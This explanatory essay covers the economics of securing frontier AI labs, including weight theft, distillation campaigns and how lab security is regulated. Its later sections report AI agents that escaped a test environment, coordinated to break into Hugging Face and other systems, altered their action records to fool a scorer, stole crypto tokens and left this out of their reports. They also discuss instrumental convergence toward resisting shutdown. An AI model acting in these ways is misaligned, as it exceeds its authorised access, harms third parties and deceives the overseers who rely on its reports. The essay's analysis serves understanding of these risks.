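According to the same report, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. This is only somewhat reassuring, because spies often stay undetected for months and a lab that discovered a theft might not announce it. The known cases mostly involve other things.

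The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

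Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential information between 2022 and 2023 while setting up an AI business in China. The files described the chips and software of the supercomputers Google uses to train its models. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Neither thief took weights. Ding's case also shows that other labs' weaker defences don't protect a lab from its own staff. He worked at Google and had a login there, so an easier target at OpenAI would have been no use to him unless he changed jobs.

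In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the key gave them about two weeks of access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. They could use the models but not copy them, and Anthropic said that nobody had reached the weights. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

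CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes a break-in by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that they did no harm, since the work was part of a bug-hunting programme. Getting into a company's systems does not necessarily give access to its model weights, which may be much better protected. But if three people can get in, a state agency with a hundred probably can too, and it could then look for a way to the weights.

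### Copying a model by asking it questions

The largest known attempts to take frontier models' abilities use *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities without breaking in or obtaining its weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes distillation campaigns by seven labs based in China. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 23 million to Moonshot in the same months and 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic's August risk report counted a distillation attack as successful if it collected about 10,000 transcripts and made the copy clearly better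 at risky tasks. The volume attributed to Alibaba is about 15,000 times the transcript figure.

That same month, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

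The Chinese officials are right about distillation, which Anthropic itself calls a legitimate training method. Anthropic objects to how the labs got the answers, which it says involved false identities, stolen payment cards, and other companies' API keys. Anthropic also competes with these labs, so it has a commercial reason to make their progress look like copying.

After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool and kept distilling Anthropic's models.

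Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was more willing to settle for an easier target. Before releasing a new model, it tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's employees switched to an older Anthropic model and another American lab's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Home Depot could only guess whether its attackers would have gone elsewhere, but Anthropic saw Zhipu switch and learned why.

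For a lab that wants to catch up, distillation may be a better option than theft. If an exchange cost ten cents (an invented price), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $15 million. That is somewhat more than the budget RAND assigns to an ordinary state operation, but far less than the cost of developing a frontier model. A failed attempt also does less damage, since the lab usually loses some fake accounts rather than a spy.

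But distillation gives only a partial copy, and it works only on models that the distiller can use. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. Anyone who wants a lab's unreleased models would have to steal the weights or gain access to the models inside the lab.

Better defences against distillation could therefore encourage theft. Anthropic gives this as one reason why weights will become harder to protect, according to the commentary on its August report. A state that can distil a model cheaply has less reason to steal its weights, because distillation counts towards $\pi$, the profit from its best alternative. Labs may still have good reason to make distillation harder, but those that do also need to protect their weights better.

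Those safeguards are still imperfect. Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning before anyone outside can see it, because the full reasoning is especially useful for training another model. It tested this method by training models on the transcripts a distiller would get. The safeguards clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the safeguards "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

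### Would a thief take another lab's model instead?

Suppose a foreign state values the best lab's new model at $2 billion and the second-best lab's at $1.7 billion. It can already run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, that it values at $1.2 billion. (These figures are invented.) Stealing the second lab's model would cost $10 million and leave the state $490 million better off than using the open-weight model. Stealing the best lab's model would leave it $800 million better off, before the cost of the theft. The state will therefore choose the second lab if stealing from the best would cost more than $310 million.

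The second lab and the open-weight model both protect the best lab. Without the second lab, stealing from the best lab would have to cost more than $800 million to deter the state. Without either alternative, it would have to cost more than $2 billion. With both alternatives available, and the second lab's model almost as good as the best at $1.99 billion, a cost of just over $20 million would be enough.

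In this example, a state with enough hackers to rob both labs would still leave the best lab alone. The thief in the last section robbed both firms because their money added up, but a state with two similar models would mostly use the better one. Once it has the second lab's model, the best lab's is worth only another $300 million to it. Labs therefore keep some of the relative security that cheap AI labour takes away from people with money to steal.

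The best lab still needs formidable defences, since $310 million is 31 times RAND's budget for an ordinary state operation. And the example assumes that the state only wants a good model. It could have aims for which another lab's model is no substitute:

- It may want to sabotage the leading lab's research.
- It may want a particular discovery. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies are a "significant threat" to encryption, as Faisal reports. A spy who wanted one of them would have to go to a lab that had made it.
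- It may want to read what certain people have told a chatbot, which makes the lab a stepping stone. Some of the requests that Anthropic says DeepSeek forwarded to Claude contained working passwords for a Russian government database. A spy interested in a ministry whose staff use one company's chatbot gains nothing by breaking into another's.

Weights also lose value quickly. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a stolen model may give a state an advantage for less than a year. This makes a single theft less worthwhile, especially if the copying takes six months, but it gives a state a reason to stay inside the lab and copy each new model. And if a model can speed up AI research, a state could use those months to improve its own models and keep part of the advantage after the stolen model is out of date.

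The commentator on Anthropic's report thinks theft may already matter less, because he considers the freely available GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If he is right, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos 5 instead of downloading GLM 5.3. But the argument doesn't apply to the stronger models the labs have not released, or to a lab's discoveries.

### A theft from the weakest lab

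A lab that diverts a thief to a rival gains less than a householder whose alarm sends a burglar next door. Suppose five labs have similar models, and stealing one would cost a state $300 million at each of four labs and $10 million at the fifth. The state can get a frontier model for $10 million, even if the four careful labs double their defences.

Those four labs have kept their own weights, but the state now has a model with nearly the same abilities and none of the safeguards, which it can use against them and everybody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful. The public's safety therefore depends on the least protected lab whose model is good enough to be dangerous, and ranking labs shows only which one a thief is likely to choose.

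This also limits what the careful labs can achieve by themselves. The best-protected lab could spend a billion dollars on security without making it any harder for a state to get a frontier model, while the same money spent at the fifth lab might make getting one 30 times as expensive. But competing companies seldom pay for each other's security.

### What more protection would cost

Thiergart and colleagues' draft shows how far level 5 is from current lab practice. The network used to develop the most sensitive models would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights would stay in separate areas, each inside a single building, and only approved and signed software could run there. Staff would need to pass deep vetting, and nobody could enter the most secure areas alone. The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle secrets, including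 shielding against stray radio signals.

Moving large amounts of data between those areas would mean carrying encrypted disks, so labs would struggle to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues say this may be infeasible. They also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

Some of this takes years to arrange, because chipmakers have to design security features into new chips and the buildings have to be constructed. The draft therefore recommends that labs start on the slowest parts now, so that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but their companies have not necessarily agreed to follow it.

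For companies that already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, slower research is probably a bigger worry than the building costs. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

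Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, describes an attempt to measure that slowdown. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and was running work on the prototype to see how much productivity the company would lose. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had put little effort into physical security of the same standard. It has not published how much productivity it lost.

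As a rough calculation, suppose a lab is eight months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict security would slow its research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year. A theft would erase the lead. If keeping the lead is all that matters, the security is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points. A smaller reduction could be enough if a stolen model without safeguards would do other harm.

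A lab may see this differently because it also has rivals at home. If only one lab accepts the 10% slowdown, it falls behind other American labs, which still benefit from states having one less place to steal a model. If every lab has to accept it, none loses ground to the others. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist help.

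*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing such requirements gradually. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their weights and training, and the rules would tighten as models become more capable. The paper also predicts that companies will need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach the top of the scale.

Somebody would also need to check that labs follow the rules. RAND's study of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that regulators need capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance with security standards. Verification is especially important for AI labs because of the secrecy around their controls. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes classing the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", but that would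 apply only after the theft.

The main argument against strict security rules is that they could slow American labs while foreign competitors continue at full speed. If the foreign labs are already close behind, even a small slowdown might end the lead that the rules were supposed to protect. But slowing down matters much less if a competitor can steal the leading model anyway.

There is also little time to find out what the rules would cost. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams. That is at least a year before the earliest date Thiergart and colleagues hope to have level 5 ready.

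## Does a misaligned AI system act like an attacker who wants you in particular?

Linwei Ding worked at Google, so he could take its files without breaking in. A lab's own AI model is in a similar position, since it runs on the lab's computers and often needs access to other systems to do its work. Defences meant to stop outsiders don't help much if the model itself is the threat.

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Many such systems are just annoying, like a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned it good ratings in training. The more serious worry is a system capable enough to work out that people could stop it, and to act to prevent them from doing so.

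Suppose a model has come to value high test scores above everything else. Retraining it, restricting it or switching it off could lower its scores, so it has a reason to stop its developer from doing any of these. Systems with very different goals also have reasons to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because those things help with almost any goal. Theorists call this *instrumental convergence*.

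Only a model's overseers can correct or stop it, so no other victim can take their place. A model at Anthropic gains nothing by deceiving the staff of OpenAI, who can't retrain it. In the notation used for the two firms, the profit from the best alternative, $\pi$, is zero, so the overseers are safe only if $C_j > G_j$. A lab can't divert its own model to rival labs by monitoring it twice as well as they monitor theirs. Other labs might matter if the model tried to copy itself onto somebody else's computers, but it would have to get past its own lab first.

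None of this requires the model to dislike anyone. The burglar who wants the painting has nothing against its owner.

### A search that finds whatever flaw exists

The comparison between AI and computer security owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents it as a conversation between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who doesn't understand why secure software is so much harder to write than software that merely works.

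Coral imagines a program that reads one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about $10^{2400}$ different inputs. If $10^{100}$ of them make the program misbehave, only one input in $10^{2300}$ is bad. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may still find one.

Amber concludes that the programmer is up against a clever opponent. Coral says this is almost right, but what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Optimization here means any process that systematically favours some outcomes over others. A hacker does this, and so does a training procedure that strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so either can find a flaw that chance probably wouldn't.

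Adding more barriers therefore helps less than it seems to. Amber suggests encrypting a file of passwords and hiding the key somewhere else on the computer. Coral asks whether using seven keys hidden in seven places would be better still. It wouldn't, because someone who has read the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk. Lohn's calculation about stacked defences assumed that this doesn't happen. Coral would store only a scrambled version of each password that nobody can turn back into the original, so the defence no longer depends on keeping anyone away from the file.

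Yudkowsky then steps out of the dialogue to apply this to AI. Someone had told him that a system was unlikely to improve itself very fast while nobody was watching. He replied that it shouldn't be anyone's job to guess whether it would. The developer can have the system measure its own improvement, stop after a set amount, and wait for a programmer to check it, so the speed doesn't matter. More generally, he says developers should never run a search "that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty".

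Most of the defences described so far raise $C_j$, the cost of a successful attack. Yudkowsky's advice amounts to reducing $G_j$ to zero by building a system that has nothing to gain from getting past its overseers. This is hard to do because researchers have no sure way to prevent misalignment, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Developers therefore still need the other defences in case the system they build is misaligned.

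### A little sunlight

Relative security might still protect humanity if a very powerful system had better things to take elsewhere. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A machine that wanted energy could collect the rest, and it might leave the Earth alone because taking our share would add little and people would resist.

Yudkowsky answered this hope in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. He compared it to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault would never miss $77, but he doesn't send it to everyone who would like it.

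Having little to steal doesn't protect you from an attacker who can take everything, like the thief whose software can rob both firms. A misaligned AI system that could take everything would pass over the Earth only if taking the sunlight used more resources than it gained, and the resources needed presumably fall as the system becomes more powerful.

Yudkowsky also considers whether people could survive by trading with the AI. Economists point out that, under the principle of comparative advantage, a rich country gains by trading with a poor one even if the rich country is better at making everything. He replies that the principle doesn't guarantee the weaker party enough to live on, and that it didn't keep horses from being sent to glue factories.

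Sparing the Earth would take so few of an AI system's resources that the slightest concern for people might be enough for the system to do it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued along these lines in 2023. A system that gave people's wishes one billionth of the weight it gave its own goals could still prefer to leave Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky doubts that a system would acquire even that much concern by accident. They disagree about what the system would value, and neither position depends on whether other planets are easier to exploit.

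### Nobody is attacking a training run

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison with security is misleading. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argued that security is unusual because intelligent opponents keep looking for holes, and that training a model involves no such opponent. When training data contains mislabelled examples, for instance, no opponent has chosen them to do the most harm.

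If he is right, developers can treat their mistakes the way engineers treat most faults. Wind and traffic don't look for a bridge's weakest bolt, so a bridge can have some weak bolts and stand for a century. Coral's one bad input in $10^{2300}$ would stay harmless because nothing would be searching for it.

Sceptics can also apply Herley's complaint that the claims behind some security advice can't be disproved. The claim that "a capable enough system would find the flaw" resembles "a sufficiently motivated attacker would get in", and no number of well-behaved models could disprove it.

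The main reply is that training is itself a search. A program scores a model's attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program sometimes rewards cheating, training will tend to produce a model that cheats, even though nobody intended it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, without finishing the race.

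The boat was not attacking anyone, so Pope has a point, but it did find the flaw in the scoring rule, as Yudkowsky would expect. A training error is not itself an adversary, and whether it can produce one depends on what the model learns from it. The model may learn a bad habit in one game, or a general tendency to look for ways around the rules.

### The easiest way to pass

A system with an unintended goal may also have no interest in its overseers as such. It may take whichever route to the goal is easiest, and interfere with people only if they are in the way. Such a system is opportunistic about means, which gives developers a kind of relative security, because they only have to make the forbidden route worse for the system than a permitted one.

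Suppose a model gains 100 points for passing a test and loses 5 for the effort of any attempt. Cheating succeeds 40% of the time, so it yields 35 points on average. If honest work succeeds half the time, it yields 45, and the model works honestly. But if the task is impossible to do honestly, honest work loses 5 points, and the model cheats.

The developer could respond by making cheating so hard that it succeeds less than 5% of the time, which is absolute security. It could also award 50 points for correctly reporting that a task can't be done. On an impossible task, the model would then earn 45 points for reporting, after subtracting effort, which is more than it would get by cheating. This raises $\pi$, the value of the model's best alternative, but it only works if somebody knows which tasks are impossible.

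### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It ran the models as agents that could take actions on a computer, and it had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

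Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym and were "hyperfocused" on finding one. Common Dreams quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, who said that "the AI itself was the attacker" and that no malevolent person had used the models to do harm.

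Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, described the motive as cheating on the test by stealing the answers. Two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, later found that this was not quite right. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on the groups' behalf. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another.

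OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check whether they had got each answer in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check how they got their answers, so the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

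This was a targeted attack by Verizon's test, because the agents chose Hugging Face for the records it might hold of other ExploitGym runs, and only then looked for a way in.

But the agents also tried places other than Hugging Face. On 9 July, an agent searching for solutions came across a related benchmark run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. It got into the customer's application but found nothing helpful. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own internal systems and took full control of a research cluster. Others had spent days trying to tamper with the test itself. The agents would apparently have taken the information from anyone who had it.

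The agents were therefore not after Hugging Face in particular, but they wanted something that very few victims could have. This put Hugging Face in the same position as the firm with the only $50 million drug formula. Better security than other companies of its size would not have diverted the agents, because most of those companies had nothing to do with ExploitGym. Hugging Face needed defences strong enough to stop the agents.

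A real alternative target might not have helped much either. Several hundred agents can try several places at once, and failed attempts did little to set them back. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues explain that some tasks were impossible by accident, since even a benchmark's makers can't always tell whether a flaw can be turned into an attack. That uncertainty would make it hard to reward a model for admitting defeat. OpenAI counts the lack of a safe way to give up among the main causes.

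### Did they turn on their overseers?

Little in the agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they wanted to be free of human control. At least a fifth of the recorded agents showed interest in altering the record of their actions, but in every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

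This is less comforting than it sounds, because people rely on the same records to find out what agents have done. A model that falsifies them to get a better score also misleads its overseers, even if it didn't mean to. Wijk and colleagues may also have missed other motives, because they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not study the week in which agents took over OpenAI's own cluster.

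Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Each agent had started with one small task of its own, and nobody had designed the attacker they formed together.

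Training seems to have prepared them for it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or probing the limits of the model's tools, became more common as the run went on. Training then reinforced the cheating. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, explains that when the scoring program fails to detect the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the cheat becomes more likely next time.

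Both sides can cite this evidence. Pope is right that no enemy planted the fault, which was an ordinary failure to notice cheating. Yet training uncovered the fault and strengthened the behaviour that exploited it, and the resulting model looked for flaws in other people's systems. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz had already described models that get round restrictions to finish a task as showing early forms of instrumental convergence. The July evidence fits that description better than that of a system plotting against the people in charge of it.

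### Hospital beds and a stranger's wallet

By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents in which its models did things nobody had authorised. Most happened in May or June, and the company learned of many of them only months later. The incidents differ in how much it mattered who the victim was.

In one case, an internal model doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. Its written reasoning included more than one question about whether this was ethical, but it went ahead. The automated grader didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. A badly protected website elsewhere would not have diverted this model unless it held the same data. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that models asked to look up public data broke into live systems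 and took non-public records.

The wallet case, by contrast, was opportunistic. On 26 June, OpenAI asked a model to update a cryptocurrency trading app, which needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how the model failed to get free tokens and used somebody else's. The tokens had little real value. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) adds that the model had searched for any vulnerable wallet. The model reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" and, according to Kovacs, left the payment out of its report.

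Any wallet would have served the model's purpose, so the owners of better-protected wallets were protected by being harder to rob than other owners. The government website had no such protection. In both cases, the model seems to have tried a permitted route first and looked for another when that failed.

Anthropic and Meta have the same problem as OpenAI. Both have said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes researchers' evidence of further attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. These reports cover only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so they can't show how often models behave this way.

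OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. Whether these measures work does not depend on how careful other labs are.

### Promises that depend on the neighbours

A lab can't divert its own model to a rival, so it has no good reason to base its precautions against that model on what the rival does. Some published commitments have nevertheless allowed labs to do so.

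The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, say publicly what it was doing, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which is the standard of being safer than your neighbour.

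The clause makes sense for misuse but not for misalignment. A criminal who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon will take it from any chatbot that gives it, so OpenAI's refusal prevents little if a rival's model helps freely. But if a rival's misaligned model breaks into somebody's servers, OpenAI's model is no less likely to do the same, and relaxing its safeguards could leave the world with two dangerous systems instead of one. The condition about overall risk ought to rule out relaxing safeguards in that case, but OpenAI would decide whether the condition was met.

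Anthropic's policy had a similar exception for a time. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, because a careful developer who stops alone may just leave less careful ones in the lead. That argument doesn't rely on diversion, and it may be correct. Although it gives a lab a reason to keep up with its rivals, it doesn't show that the lab's own model is safe. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made a related point about theft, that one company's security measures do much less good if other companies don't adopt them.

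The thresholds in such policies, unlike some of the safeguards, are based on what a model can do. OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking depends on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws, regardless of what other companies' models can do. After the July incident, an expert told Fortune (2026) that a plain reading of the policy would put the models at that level, though its wording leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had reached it, but said a review was under way. It also delayed its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices, according to Axios.
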